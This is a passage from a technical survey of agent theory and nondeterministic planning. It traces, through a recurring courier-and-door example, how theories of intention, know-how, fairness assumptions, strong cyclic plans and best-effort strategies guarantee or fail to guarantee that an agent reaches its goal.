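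These assumptions are strong. Suppose a bridge collapse strands a blindly committed courier for good. The axiom requires its intention to end, but the courier may not drop the intention until it believes that it is in B, so it must come to believe, falsely, that it has arrived. If its beliefs are always true, this cannot happen, so the axioms apply only if no path traps the courier before it reaches B. "Inevitable" also covers paths on which the courier only waits, so the theorem implies that it would reach B on those too.

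Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this weakness. They observe that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and that an agent cannot control whether the additional premises for single-minded and open-minded agents are true.

Two assumptions exclude different kinds of failure for a single-minded courier. The premise that it continues to believe success is possible fails if the courier sees that the bridge has collapsed. The axiom of no infinite deferral fails if the door keeps slamming forever. The courier can guarantee the premise by trying only the door, since the door can't trap it, but it can't know that the axiom will hold.

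An open-minded courier can also violate the theorem's premise by ceasing to want to be in B. Resolving not to change its mind would not be enough if it might cross the bridge, because it could then stop believing that it can reach B, and strong realism would require it to drop the goal.

### Adding intentional action

Rao and Georgeff prove another theorem in which the agent has to act. At every moment, a single-minded agent must intend some basic action, which it then attempts. After each action, it must still believe that its goal is possible, an assumption they consider reasonable in a world free of surprises. Under these conditions, the agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded.

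This change matters for an agent that reasons about its own success. In a story by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Dudley intends to save Nell from an oncoming train. Confident that he will do what he intends, he concludes that she will be saved. He then drops the intention because he sees no reason to keep it, and Nell dies. An agent that believed it would succeed whatever it did could make the same mistake. Rao and Georgeff argue that their agent avoids it because it knows that it may fail if it stops acting on its intentions.

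Even so, the proof ends by applying the earlier theorem for single-minded agents, so it still depends on the axiom of no infinite deferral. A courier at a door that slams every time can meet both new conditions, but the axiom still fails, as it did before. The courier tries the door intentionally each time, and after each slam it still believes that the door may open. The slams don't surprise it, because it knew that the door could slam.

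### Singh's theorem about know-how

Singh criticises both theories in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, a chapter of his 1994 book on multiagent systems. He objects that in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent that can recognise success can achieve it merely by persisting. He finds Rao and Georgeff's result equally unsatisfactory. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence," he writes. In his view, both theories reverse the proper order of explanation. An agent may eventually drop its intentions, but a change in its mind cannot make anything happen in the outside world.

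Singh instead requires the agent to know how to achieve what it intends. It must know of an action it can perform now, and after each possible outcome of that action it must either have succeeded or know how to continue. These actions and their possible continuations form a tree, and every branch must end in success after finitely many steps.

In his example, a person intends to swim across a river. Nothing guarantees that they will get across if they walk away from the bank, or if they can't swim and only know how to cross rivers by bridge. A guarantee requires that they know how to do what they intend and that they act on the intention.

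Singh's theorem therefore has three premises: the agent has adopted an abstract plan, carrying out that plan would bring about *p*, and the agent knows how to carry it out. The conclusion is that *p* happens in the actual course of events.

Two further conditions connect the plan to what the agent does. If the plan selects any actions as safe ways to continue, the agent performs one of them, and it keeps to the plan while carrying it out. Singh compares the first condition with Buridan's donkey, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good bales of hay. Under this condition, the donkey must go to one of them. After each action, the agent has less of the tree left to complete, so it eventually finishes and *p* comes true.

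Earlier theories had to assume that an agent eventually drops its intentions. Here, this follows from the theorem that intentions eventually succeed, provided the agent drops each intention once it has succeeded.

Singh reports that the philosophers Oddie and Tichý proved a similar theorem a decade earlier, in 1983. It showed that an agent succeeds if it is able to do something and steadfastly intends to do it. However, they defined ability partly in terms of such intentions. Under their definition, an agent has command of a way of achieving a result if steadfastly intending that result is enough for the agent to follow that way successfully. Singh defines know-how separately from intentions and then states how intentions lead to action.

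The courier does not know how to reach B in this sense. However many times it plans to try the door, the tree contains a branch on which the door slams every time. If it plans to cross the bridge, there is a branch on which the bridge collapses. The premise about know-how is therefore false from the start, even if the door then opens at the first attempt. Singh's theorem would also not apply if the door was certain to open eventually but could slam any number of times first.

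The assumption about the environment is now part of the model that determines what the agent knows how to do. Singh recognises that no action is guaranteed to succeed in real life. He gives the example that he knows how to drive to work, but the car might break down or a bridge on the way might collapse. He therefore suggests requiring success only under normal conditions and considering only models in which those conditions hold.

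Suppose the courier's designer treats a bridge collapse as abnormal and leaves it out of the model. According to the model, the courier then knows how to reach B by driving over the bridge, and the theorem guarantees that it will arrive. If the bridge collapses, the theorem is still valid, because the error is in the model.

An agent can know that Singh's premise about know-how holds within a model, because know-how is defined partly by what the agent knows. Establishing that the model includes everything that could go wrong is much harder. Singh notes that this would require specifying everything that could prevent an action and everything an action might change, two old problems in artificial intelligence that he leaves aside.

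### Getting help from another agent

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque developed CASL, a language for describing systems of communicating agents. Khan and Lespérance (2005), in *ECASL*, point out that a modeller using CASL must specify each agent's behaviour, which need not serve the agent's intentions. Their extension of CASL links behaviour to intentions and includes a success theorem based on ability.

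In their example, an agent wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, and dialling the wrong one makes the safe explode. The agent knows that a second agent has the combination and is willing to help. The first agent plans to ask for the combination, receive it and dial it.

Khan and Lespérance count the first agent as able to open the safe because it knows that it can complete this plan and that doing so will open the safe. At every step, the agent must know what to do next. If another agent has to act, the first agent must know that the other agent knows which action to take and intends to take it.

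The help is limited to specified actions. The first agent can ask the second for the combination, but it can't hand over the goal of opening the safe and let the second agent decide how to achieve it. Only one agent does the planning, and it has to know the whole plan in advance.

Khan and Lespérance prove that if an agent intends something, is able to achieve all its intentions together and behaves rationally, it will achieve what it intends in every possible course of events. An agent behaves rationally here if it chooses a plan that no other plan beats on the goals achieved, commits to that plan and carries it out. The theorem requires the ability to achieve all the intentions together because an agent that could achieve only some of them might choose to pursue the others.

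The theorems explicitly exclude outside events, meaning actions that the planning agent does not intend. Help from the second agent is not an outside event, because the planning agent intends it. The definition of ability also requires the planning agent to know that this help will come. An agent can therefore know that it meets the premise about ability, but it cannot infer from this whether the real world contains outside events that the model leaves out.

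If a doorkeeper could open the door and would do so on request, the courier could plan to ask him, and the theorem would guarantee its arrival. The model excludes the possibility that the wind slams the door. If the courier doesn't know what the doorkeeper intends, it is not able to reach B in this sense, even if he would have let it through.

Khan and Lespérance also describe how an agent could respond to each outside event by abandoning its current plan and committing to a new rational one, as long as it has not achieved its goal and such a plan exists. They refer to separate work by Khan for the details and state no success theorem for this case in the paper. The agent might never finish if, for example, a door keeps slamming shut.

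### Requiring a plan the agent believes in

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), Creel, Menzel and Ioerger tried to repair Cohen and Levesque's theory while keeping persistent goals. They distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong intention, which also includes a plan that the agent believes will succeed if it carries it out now.

They then introduce their own axiom of no infinite deferral. It requires an agent with a persistent goal to form a strong intention to achieve it at some point, unless the agent comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. In the Everest example, Singh would eventually need to intend a plan that he believed would put Kohl on the summit.

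As written, though, the axiom does not exclude an agent that procrastinates forever. Its condition again negates a BEFORE formula, so it holds only if the agent eventually drops the goal. An agent that never drops its goal doesn't meet the condition and can put off acting indefinitely. Keeping Cohen and Levesque's original axiom would exclude this agent, but would also bring back the assumption that allowed persistence to guarantee success.

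Creel and colleagues argue that a strong intention leads to success if the agent is right that its plan will work. Their assumption about the environment is therefore that this prediction is true. The courier knows that the door might slam, so it never believes its next attempt is certain to succeed and never forms a strong intention. An overconfident courier might form one before each attempt, but if the door slams on every attempt, its prediction is always wrong. To know that its prediction is right, the courier would have to know in advance that the door will open.

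Singh's 1992 critique had also noted that Cohen and Levesque do not assume fairness, meaning that an action an agent attempts repeatedly eventually succeeds. Under the fair outcomes assumption, a courier that tries the door again after every slam would eventually succeed, and would then drop its goal because it had reached B. The assumption would not help a courier that only waits.

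## Planning on the assumption that the environment is fair

Researchers in automated planning have defined a good plan in terms of trying again after each failure, and they have proved that the plans meeting this definition are exactly those that succeed when outcomes are fair. They took the idea of fairness from computer scientists who wanted to prove that programs finish.

### Fairness between programs

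When several programs share a machine, a scheduler decides which one runs next. If one program never gets a turn, the group could run forever. In *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981), Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi asked when a fair scheduler guarantees that such a group will stop.

Lehmann and colleagues' first condition, impartiality, requires every program to take infinitely many steps in any run that goes on forever. This gives the wrong answer when one program can finish early. Suppose the first of two programs takes a single step and ends, while the second counts upwards without limit. No infinite run is impartial, because the first program has only one step to take. Every impartial run is therefore finite, so assuming impartiality implies that both programs are sure to stop, although the second never does. Lehmann and colleagues reject this result and replace impartiality with justice,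 also called weak fairness, which requires nothing of a program that has ended. The run in which the second program counts forever is just, so the programs are not sure to stop.

When two programs share a resource that only one can use at a time, one may keep taking and releasing it forever while the other waits. Justice allows this run because the resource, like the gate that keeps shutting for a moment, never stays available, but strong fairness excludes it.

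Researchers then extended fairness from the scheduling of several programs to the choices made within one. Francez (1986), in *Fair Termination of Concurrent Processes*, notes that interest in fair termination came from concurrency, but that almost all the recent results were about programs that make arbitrary choices. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) give a small example, a loop that on each pass either does nothing or switches itself off. In a fair run, the loop must eventually switch itself off. The usual way to prove that a program stops is to find a quantity that decreases at every step, but no such quantity exists here because doing nothing leaves the program unchanged. The courier's door has the same structure, since a slam returns the courier to its starting state.

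### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

In planning, fairness applies to the outcomes of the agent's actions. The planner knows each action's possible outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurs. Any outside event counts as part of an action's outcome, as in the models of De Giacomo and Lespérance. A plan is usually a policy, a simple kind of strategy that assigns one action to each state regardless of how the agent got there.

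Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

- A weak plan has a chance of success, so at least one course of events leads to the goal.
- A strong plan reaches the goal in every course of events.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat itself, but from every state it can lead to, the agent can still reach the goal by following the plan.

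The courier's simplest plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Weak | Strong | Strong cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the door forever | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross the bridge | Yes | No | No |
| Wait forever | No | No | No |

The door plan is strong cyclic because the door may still open for the courier after a slam, but the bridge plan is not, since a collapse leaves the courier in a trap.

In *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999), Daniele, Traverso and Vardi defined strong cyclic plans in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Their algorithm returns such a plan if one exists and otherwise reports failure. Their definition doesn't mention fairness, and a strong cyclic plan can loop forever without reaching the goal. In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (2018), D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina observe that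 researchers had mostly given informal descriptions of the environments in which these plans succeed. They stated in logic the condition such an environment must meet and proved that it is the right one.

### Why retrying works

The condition is the fair outcomes assumption: if the agent performs an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. The proof supposes that a strong cyclic plan fails in spite of this and derives a contradiction:

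1. Suppose a run follows the plan, has fair outcomes and never reaches the goal. The plan always provides a next action before the goal, so the run is infinite.
2. The model has finitely many states, so the run visits some state *s* infinitely often.
3. The plan is strong cyclic, so some path leads from *s* to the goal under the plan. Call the states on this path *s*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on up to *sₙ*, where the goal holds.
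4. The plan prescribes the same action every time the agent is in *s*, so the agent performs it there infinitely often. Since *s₁* is a possible outcome, the run also visits *s₁* infinitely often.
5. The same reasoning leads from *s₁* to *s₂*, and eventually to *sₙ*. The run therefore reaches the goal after all.

For the courier at the door, the path has only one step. If the courier tried the door infinitely often, the door would have to open.

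D'Ippolito and colleagues also prove the converse, that only strong cyclic plans succeed in every run with fair outcomes. Suppose a plan, such as the bridge plan, can lead to a state from which it can't reach the goal. A run that reaches this state could continue with fair outcomes, for instance if each action's possible outcomes occur in rotation. Fairness depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the finitely many steps before that state can't make the run unfair. The plan therefore fails in a run with fair outcomes.

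The guarantee holds only if the courier is willing to keep trying the door until it gets through, however many attempts that takes. Suppose it tries forty times and then crosses the bridge. The assumption allows a run in which the door slams all forty times and the bridge then collapses. A limit of a million attempts would also void the guarantee. Singh's advice to decide in advance how much effort an intention is worth may be sensible, but an agent that follows it at the door can no longer rely on this theorem.

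### Two coins

The words "in the same state" are essential to the assumption. In an example by D'Ippolito and colleagues, an agent's goal is to have two coins lying heads up on a table. It has to pick up both coins together, flip the first and then flip the second. Repeating this until both coins show heads is a strong cyclic plan.

Suppose the first coin lands heads and the second tails on the first round, the reverse happens on the second round, and the rounds keep alternating. Each coin lands heads and tails infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads. A weaker assumption, that every action has each of its outcomes infinitely often over the whole run, would allow this. The fair outcomes assumption excludes it, because the agent flips the second coin infinitely often while the first shows heads, and every one of those flips lands tails.

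Under the stricter assumption, nobody coordinates the outcomes against the agent. That is plausible for coins and weather, but less so for events caused by a rival. For example, a doorkeeper who wanted to keep the courier out could slam the door every time.

### Logical and probabilistic fairness

The fair outcomes assumption is stated without probabilities, but a natural reason to believe it is that each attempt has some fixed chance of success. If the door opens with probability *p* at each attempt, the probability of *n* slams in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

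*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) compares two notions of fairness. Under stochastic fairness, each action in each state has a fixed probability distribution over its outcomes. Every possible outcome has a positive probability, though the agent may not know what it is. A plan solves the problem if it achieves the goal with probability 1.

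When the goal is to reach some state, the same plans count as solutions under both notions. The exact probabilities make no difference either. Trying the door until it opens is a solution whether it opens half the time or once in a million attempts.

The notions can disagree about goals that involve a pattern of events. In one example, an agent moves between three places in a row: left, middle and right. From either end it always moves to the middle, and from the middle it may move either way, and it can't control which. Its goal is to be on the left at some point and on the left again two steps later.

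Suppose the agent keeps moving from left to middle to right to middle and back to left. It leaves the middle in each direction infinitely often, so its outcomes are fair, but it never returns to the left in two steps and so never achieves the goal. Under stochastic fairness, each visit to the left gives the agent the same positive chance of returning two steps later, so it eventually does so with probability 1. Since the agent has only one possible action, the problem has a solution under stochastic fairness but not if fairness only requires each outcome to occur infinitely often.

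As with the coins, the outcomes in this run follow a pattern. The agent goes right whenever it has come from the left, but the state "middle" doesn't record where it came from. If the modeller split that state into "middle, coming from the left" and "middle, coming from the right", the assumption of fair outcomes would exclude the run.

Planning algorithms often make a similar change. They extend the state with a record of the agent's progress towards a complicated goal, then look for a plan that reaches a target in the enlarged model. Aminof and colleagues show that this is valid under stochastic fairness but can produce false solutions under logical fairness, because assuming fair outcomes in the enlarged model is stronger than assuming them in the original. They found this mistake in several published theorems, including one from 2018 by two of them, De Giacomo and Rubin.

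This kind of error can't occur in the other direction, because runs with unfair outcomes have probability zero under stochastic fairness. A plan with finite memory that works under logical fairness also works with probability 1.

### A door that rusts

An attempt can always have a positive chance and still leave eventual success in doubt. Suppose the courier's door rusts, so that attempt *k* succeeds with probability 1/(*k* + 1)², whatever happened before. The first attempt has a chance of 1/4, the second 1/9 and the third 1/16. The probability that the first *n* attempts all fail is

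(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²).

Each factor 1 − 1/*j*² equals (*j* − 1)(*j* + 1)/*j*², so the product can be written as

(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × …

Most of the numbers cancel, which leaves (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)). This is 3/4 after one attempt and 2/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2 as *n* grows. A courier that tries the door forever therefore has a 1/2 probability of never reaching B, even though every attempt has some chance of success.

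The probability that this courier fails forty times in a row is 42/82, or about 0.51, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which the door never opens. After forty failures, the probability that it will ever open is only 1/42. If each attempt instead had a fixed 1/4 chance of success, the courier would still get through eventually with probability 1, even after forty failures.

Eventual success can still have probability 1 when the chances shrink. If attempt *k* succeeded with probability 1/(*k* + 1), independently of the others, the probability that the first *n* attempts all fail would be 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. In general, when attempts are independent and none is certain to succeed, eventual success has probability 1 if and only if their chances add up to infinity. For the rusting door, they add up to only about 0.64.

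Aminof and colleagues mention outside events and changing probabilities among the reasons an agent may not know its chances. But their formal definition requires a fixed distribution for each state and action, which the rusting door doesn't have. Including the number of past attempts in the state would make the distributions fixed, but the model would have infinitely many states. The courier would never try the door twice in the same state, so fair outcomes would hold trivially and the proof above would fail at its second step.

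### Stating assumptions about the environment

So far, the same fairness assumption has applied to every action. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* lets a modeller specify which actions are fair and under what conditions. Each assumption has the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. If the agent performs an action from A infinitely often in the same state, and actions from B only finitely often, then each outcome of the action from A must follow infinitely often. If B is empty, this is the usual fairness assumption for the actions in A. If the modeller makes no assumptions, only strong plans are solutions.

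The condition about B is useful when a model leaves out exact quantities. Suppose a robot wants to clear a block that has others stacked on top of it, and the model records only whether any remain, so removing one may leave some or none. If the robot puts each block back right after removing it, the usual assumption implies that it will eventually find the stack cleared, since that is a possible outcome of every removal. But a real stack of five would alternate between five and four forever. If removing blocks is in A and putting them back is in B, the assumption no longer applies to a robot that keeps putting blocks back, so the planner rejects this plan.

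Both sets contain actions that the agent performs, so B can't refer to a stranger who keeps adding blocks. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, use a more general definition, in which an assumption is a set of environment strategies. A plan has to achieve the goal against every environment strategy in the set:

for every σ_env in Ω, π(σ_ag, σ_env) is in Γ

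Here σ_ag is the agent's strategy, σ_env is an environment strategy, and π(σ_ag, σ_env) is the course of events they produce together. Ω is the set of environment strategies that the agent considers possible, and Γ is the set of courses of events that achieve the goal. The rules of the courier's world are one assumption about which environment strategies are possible, and fair outcomes can be another.

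This definition also allows assumptions about outside events that don't depend on what the agent tries. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) gives an algorithm for assumptions that combine a condition the environment eventually brings about with one that always holds. The agent's task can combine the same two kinds of condition.

Suppose, for example, that a repair crew will reinforce the courier's bridge at some point, and that a reinforced bridge never collapses. The courier can then guarantee its arrival by waiting for the crew and crossing afterwards. Waiting, which achieved nothing in the original world, is now part of a successful plan because of an outside event that the courier cannot influence. However, the courier cannot work out from the assumption how long it will have to wait.

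*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, from 2025, still describes the environment by its possible strategies.

### Making the assumption false

One way to plan under an assumption is to look for a strategy that guarantees the statement "if the assumption holds, the agent reaches its goal". However, this statement is also true whenever the assumption is false, and the agent may be able to make the assumption false.

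Suppose the courier's designer assumes that the door will open at some point. The door can open only when the courier tries it, so if the courier waits forever or drives into the ditch, the door never opens. The statement "if the door opens at some point, the courier reaches B" is then true.

Aminof and colleagues avoid this by allowing an assumption about the environment only if at least one environment strategy makes it true whatever the agent does. "The door opens at some point" fails this test, because no environment strategy can open the door for a courier that only waits. "If the courier keeps trying the door, it eventually opens" passes, because the environment can open the door at the first attempt. This assumption is true even if the courier waits forever, but the courier then doesn't reach B, so waiting no longer counts as a solution.

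Fair outcomes also passes the test. The environment can satisfy it against any agent by producing the possible outcomes of each action in rotation.

Rao and Georgeff's axiom of no infinite deferral, which requires every intention to end, constrains the agent's own behaviour as well as the environment. A blindly committed courier with true beliefs keeps its intention to reach B until it arrives. If it only waits, nothing the environment does can bring it there, so its intention never ends and the axiom is violated. Because the axiom rules this case out, their theorem could imply that even an idle courier arrives.

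Planning under an assumption that passes the test still differs slightly from guaranteeing the conditional statement. Aminof and colleagues show this with a small abstract example. In a concrete version, a telephone may ring before the agent decides whether to answer. The assumption is that the agent answers if the phone rings, and the goal is that the agent doesn't answer if it rings.

The environment can guarantee the assumption only by never letting the phone ring, since the agent might not answer. If the phone never rings, the agent achieves its goal whatever its strategy. An agent that would answer therefore succeeds under the assumption, but it does not guarantee the conditional statement. If the phone did ring, this agent would answer, so the assumption would be true and the goal would not be achieved. The conditional statement is more demanding because it also covers environments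 that satisfy the assumption only because of what this agent does.

Despite this difference, Aminof and colleagues prove that one problem has a solution exactly when the other does. Any strategy that guarantees the conditional also works under the assumption, because the agent then faces only environments that always satisfy the assumption. For the other direction, suppose no strategy guarantees the conditional. Donald Martin's 1975 theorem about infinite games implies that the environment then has a strategy that makes the assumption true and the goal false whatever the agent does. Because this environment strategy always satisfies the assumption, the agent has to allow for it, so no agent strategy works under the assumption either.

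A planner can check the assumption first and then use existing methods to solve for the conditional. For assumptions written in the standard temporal logic, the time needed for the check can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

The test excludes assumptions that an agent could make false, but it does not show that an assumption is true. "The bridge never collapses" also passes, because the environment can always let the bridge hold. If the designer assumes only this, crossing the bridge is guaranteed to succeed, but trying the door isn't. If the designer assumes only fair outcomes, the reverse is true. The courier's best plan depends on which assumption its designer chose, and the designer needs to know something about the actual door and bridge to choose well.

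### No deadline

Apt and colleagues explain that fairness allows one processor to be arbitrarily many times faster than another, as long as the ratio stays finite. For the same reason, the fair outcomes assumption does not help an agent with limited time.

Suppose the courier's battery lasts for a hundred attempts. The state then has to include the remaining charge. Each attempt uses some of it, so the courier never tries the door twice in the same state, and if the door slams a hundred times, the courier is in a trap. Trying the door is therefore no longer a strong cyclic plan, even if outcomes are fair.

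*Finitary fairness* describes a stricter requirement, which for the door would mean that the number of slams in a row has some upper limit, though nobody needs to know what it is. A program that works under this assumption works with every fair scheduler that has finitely many states. But the courier still can't tell when to give up, because forty slams are consistent with a limit of either fifty or a million. If the courier knew the probability that the door would open, it could at least calculate its expected wait.

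### No evidence against it

One could object that the assumption of fair outcomes has no content, because no finite number of slams contradicts it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticised fairness in this way. Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* that his argument would also make it meaningless to require that a program terminate, because watching a program for a finite time can't show that it will never terminate. Lamport later added that the real argument for fairness is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

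This is a good defence of fairness in program verification, where an engineer can often prove from the code that a program terminates or that a scheduler is fair. A courier at a door usually has no code to examine. It may know how doors of this kind behave, but it can't disprove the fairness assumption through its own attempts.

The plan also ignores the evidence from those attempts. A policy depends only on the current state, and after forty slams the courier is in the same state as before, so it does the same thing whether the slams were bad luck or the door is rusting shut. A courier that allowed for rust would treat the slams as a reason to consider the bridge.

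### Traps

A strong cyclic plan must avoid every trap, so even a very unlikely event can disqualify a plan. Suppose that each time the courier tries the door, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a landslide permanently buries it and destroys the bridge. Trying the door is then no longer a strong cyclic plan, although the courier would almost certainly get through if the door usually opened within a few attempts. No other plan is strong cyclic either, so a planner like that of Daniele, Traverso and Vardi would report failure.

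A modeller can leave the landslide out, much as Singh suggested considering only normal conditions, but the guarantee then holds only if no landslide happens. If the modeller includes it, the definition of a strong cyclic plan does not help choose a plan for the courier. The definition of a weak plan rules out the ditch, but it accepts both a courier that tries the door once and then waits forever and one that keeps trying until the door opens or the landslide comes. The second courier reaches B whenever the first does, and also when the door opens at a later attempt. The definition of best-effort strategies uses this kind of comparison.

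## Strategies that no other strategy beats

Trying the door until it opens is better than trying once and then waiting, even though neither is certain to bring the courier to B. Researchers have based two definitions of rational choice on comparisons like this. One compares plans across the facts the agent doesn't know, and the other compares strategies across everything the environment might do.

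### Plans compared across unknown facts

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (1995), in *Goals and Rational Action in the Situation Calculus*, treat a course of action as rational if no alternative achieves the agent's goals in all the same situations and at least one more. They compare courses of action across the situations that the agent can't tell apart from the real one.

In *ECASL*, Khan and Lespérance give a formula for a ranking of this kind. A plan δ₁ is at least as good as a plan δ₂ in situation *s* if

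∀s′. [K(s′, s) ∧ ∃s″. (Do(δ₂, s′, s″) ∧ W(s″, s))] → ∃s″. (Do(δ₁, s′, s″) ∧ W(s″, s))

K(s′, s) means that the agent in *s* thinks it may be in *s′*, and W(s″, s) means that *s″* satisfies all the goals the agent has in *s*. So wherever the agent thinks it may be, if δ₂ can achieve all the agent's goals from there, δ₁ can too. A plan is rational if no other plan is strictly better and the agent always has enough information to continue with it.

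Khan and Lespérance illustrate the ranking with an agent that faces a locked safe and considers many combinations possible. Dialling 17 opens the safe only if the combination is 17, while asking the helpful second agent opens it whichever combination is correct. They prove that asking is at least as good as any other plan.

Without the helper, the formula gives the odd result that no guess is rational. It compares each plan with every other plan in the language, including those the agent can't carry out. One of these is "Dial the combination, whatever it is", which the agent can't carry out because it doesn't know the number. This plan opens the safe in every situation, so it beats every guess. If the formula compared only plans the agent could carry out, dialling 17 and dialling 42 would each succeed where the other failed, so neither would beat the other. Both would beat leaving the safe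 alone, as long as the agent wanted only to open it.

The formula also ranks a plan that achieves one of two goals no higher than a plan that achieves neither. In *Rational action in agent programs with prioritized goals* (2003), Sardiña and Shapiro extended the theory of Shapiro and colleagues to goals of different importance and built it into a programming language. The programmer can leave some choices in a program open, and a special construct searches for the most rational way to carry out the program given the agent's knowledge and priorities.

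Ranking goals by importance can decide between two plans when neither would otherwise beat the other. Suppose the courier cares most about not getting stranded, then about reaching B, and compares plans on the more important goal first. It could get stranded if it takes the bridge but not if it takes the door, so the door is the better plan.

Khan and Lespérance omit outside events, so their ranking covers uncertainty about the present but not what others might do later. In the blocks world, building the green tower first and building it second would rank equally, even though the stranger might interfere. They suggest choosing a new plan after each outside event, but that may be too late, because the stranger may already have covered the green block.

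### Strategies compared across environments

The second definition compares strategies by the environments in which they succeed. Game theorists call a strategy admissible if no other strategy dominates it. They first used the idea for games described by a table of moves and results. *Admissibility in Infinite Games* (Berwanger, 2007) extended it to games that may go on forever, and Faella applied it to positions from which a player can't force a win.

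Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, combined admissibility with assumptions about the environment. Let Ω again be the set of environment strategies that satisfy the assumption, Γ the set of courses of events that achieve the goal, and π(σ, σ_env) the course of events that two strategies produce together. An agent strategy σ₁ is at least as good as σ₂ if

for every σ_env in Ω, if π(σ₂, σ_env) is in Γ, then π(σ₁, σ_env) is in Γ

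A strategy σ₁ strictly dominates σ₂ if σ₁ is at least as good as σ₂ but σ₂ is not at least as good as σ₁. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

A best-effort strategy need not be better than the alternatives, or even comparable with them. Researchers call a strategy "dominant" if it is at least as good as every other. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) summarises the relationships: every strategy that guarantees the goal is dominant, every dominant strategy is best-effort, and if some strategy guarantees the goal, every best-effort strategy does too.

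The new standard therefore agrees with the success standard whenever the agent can guarantee its goal. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) makes the same point about planning, noting that if a strong plan exists, looking for a best-effort plan amounts to looking for a strong one.

### A test for each history

Comparing a strategy with every alternative in every environment would be hopeless in practice, but there is an equivalent test that looks at one history at a time. Each history has one of three values:

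- It is winning if the agent can guarantee the goal from there.
- It is losing if the agent can't reach the goal from there, whatever it and the environment do.
- It is pending otherwise, so the agent may still succeed but can't be sure of it.

A strategy is best-effort if and only if it guarantees the goal from every winning history it can lead to, and can still succeed in at least one possible course of events from every pending history it can lead to.

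A strategy that fails the test isn't best-effort, because the agent could improve on it. Suppose that after some history *h* the strategy no longer guarantees a goal that the agent could guarantee, or has no chance of reaching a goal that is still reachable. The agent could replace what the strategy does after *h* with something better and leave the rest unchanged. The new strategy would succeed in every environment where the old one does, and in at least one more.

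The other half of the proof shows that nothing strictly dominates a strategy σ that passes the test:

1. Suppose that another strategy, σ′, reaches the goal in some environment where σ fails. Let *h* be the history after which the two first choose different actions there.
2. Since σ fails after *h* in this environment, it doesn't guarantee the goal from *h*. It passes the test, so no strategy can guarantee the goal from *h*. There is therefore an environment in which σ′ fails after *h*.
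3. Since σ′ sometimes reaches the goal after *h*, the history isn't losing. By the test, σ also reaches the goal after *h* in some environment.
4. Combine these two environments. Up to *h*, events are the same in both. Afterwards, the combined environment behaves in the way that defeats σ′ if the agent takes the action σ′ prescribes, and in the way that suits σ if it takes the other action.
5. In the combined environment σ succeeds and σ′ fails, so σ′ doesn't dominate σ.

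Step 4 relies on an environment whose behaviour can depend on what the agent has just done. If the assumption about the environment is a condition on courses of events, as it is for Aminof and colleagues, the combined environment always satisfies that condition, because every course of events in it could also occur in one of the original environments.

### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

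The test also provides a recipe for a best-effort strategy. If the goal is to reach some state, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. From a winning history, follow a strategy that guarantees the goal.
2. From a pending history, take the first step of a shortest course of events that leads to the goal, even though it depends on the environment's help.
3. From a losing history, do anything.

If the environment helps enough to make the history winning, the agent switches to the strategy that guarantees the goal. Otherwise, it applies the recipe again in the new history. The recipe passes the test everywhere, so at least one best-effort strategy exists. Aminof and colleagues use the same combination for more complicated goals. Their algorithm solves one game in which the environment opposes the agent and another in which the two cooperate, and combines the solutions.

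A best-effort strategy always exists, as *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes, whereas a strategy that guarantees the goal may not. In the worst case, the time needed to find a best-effort strategy grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas for the goal and the assumption. The same is true of looking for a guarantee, and a best-effort strategy provides the guarantee if there is one. Before the 2021 paper, subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", the best bound on the time involved four exponentials instead of two.

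Programs can now compute these strategies for planning problems of moderate size. *FONDANT* (2026) presents a planner that sorts each problem into one of three classes, according to whether the agent has a strong plan, only a weak one, or none. It solved 46 of 47 published test problems, mostly about lifts and about cars that may get flat tyres. An older program, BeSyftP, solved 34 and ran out of time on the other 13. Both programs gave the same classification for each of the 34 problems they both solved. FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP took 75, although BeSyftP was faster on the family of seven small test cases.

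### The courier's best-effort strategies

Under the courier's original rules, every history in which it is neither in B nor stranded is pending. The test then gives these verdicts:

- Driving into the ditch is not best-effort, because it turns a pending history into a losing one for certain.
- Waiting forever is not best-effort, because the courier has no chance of arriving.
- Trying the door once and then waiting forever fails for the same reason as soon as the door has slammed.
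- Trying the door forever is best-effort, because the door may always open next time.
- Crossing the bridge at once is also best-effort, because the bridge may hold. If it collapses, the history is losing and the test asks nothing more of the courier.

The courier has no dominant strategy. The door is better if it opens and the bridge would have collapsed, but the bridge is better if it holds and the door would have slammed shut forever.

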